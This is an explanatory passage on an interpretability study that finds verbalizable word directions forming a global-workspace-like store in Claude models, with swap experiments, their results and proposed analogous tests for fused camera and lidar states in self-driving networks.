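A state that many modules can read resembles the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, a common store through which specialised processes share information. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such a store in Anthropic's Claude models. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

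Their method finds a direction in the activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. At each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations h_ℓ affects the final layer at the current and later words, and average the result over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This matrix, combined with the model's output weights, gives the directions that make each word more likely. The researchers then swapped one direction for another and observed what changed. The table also gives a possible driving version of each test.

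| Property | Result in language models | Possible test in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed the sport that the model said it had thought of | Swap "pedestrian" for "cyclist" and check the object list |
| Control by instruction | "Orange" became active when the model had to think of citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | Change the route to a left turn and check whether features for the left-turn light become active |
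| Internal reasoning | Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the number of legs from 8 to 6 | Swap "red light" for "green light" and check the planned stop |
| Flexible use | Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent | Make one swap and check detection, prediction and planning |
| Selectivity | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which author the model named, but it continued the text in Spanish | Find functions that don't respond to a swap, such as emergency braking from raw radar |

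In the systematic test of flexible use, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly active along its word direction.

Most of these tests could be run on a driving network with small changes. The main obstacle is that a planner outputs paths and has no vocabulary, so the same calculation would find directions for braking and steering but not for "pedestrian". A detector's list of classes could serve as a small vocabulary, and probes or sparse autoencoders could supply other directions.

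Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's activation pattern into a part made up of a few word directions and a remainder. The first part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was swapped. An interaction between camera and lidar could likewise account for little of the variance in a fused state and still determine what the car does.

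A network could pass these tests without integrating its sensors. Language models have no obviously separable input processors, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, so the tests don't examine how separate streams combine. A tracker's object list would pass the tests for report and flexible use because several modules read it, even if each entry came from a single sensor.

Their experiment with ambiguous inputs could be adapted to test this. The researchers blended the input codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and gradually changed the proportions. The activations changed smoothly with the blend in the early layers, but from just over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other.

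In a car, researchers could blend the camera features of a bollard and a pedestrian, find the proportion at which the fused state switches from one to the other, and repeat the test with different lidar data. If the switch occurs at 50 per cent pedestrian when the lidar points are too sparse to show a shape, but at 30 per cent when they trace a pair of legs, the lidar has changed how the fused state represents the same image. If the network stored a separate classification for each sensor, the camera's classification would switch at 50 per cent in both cases.
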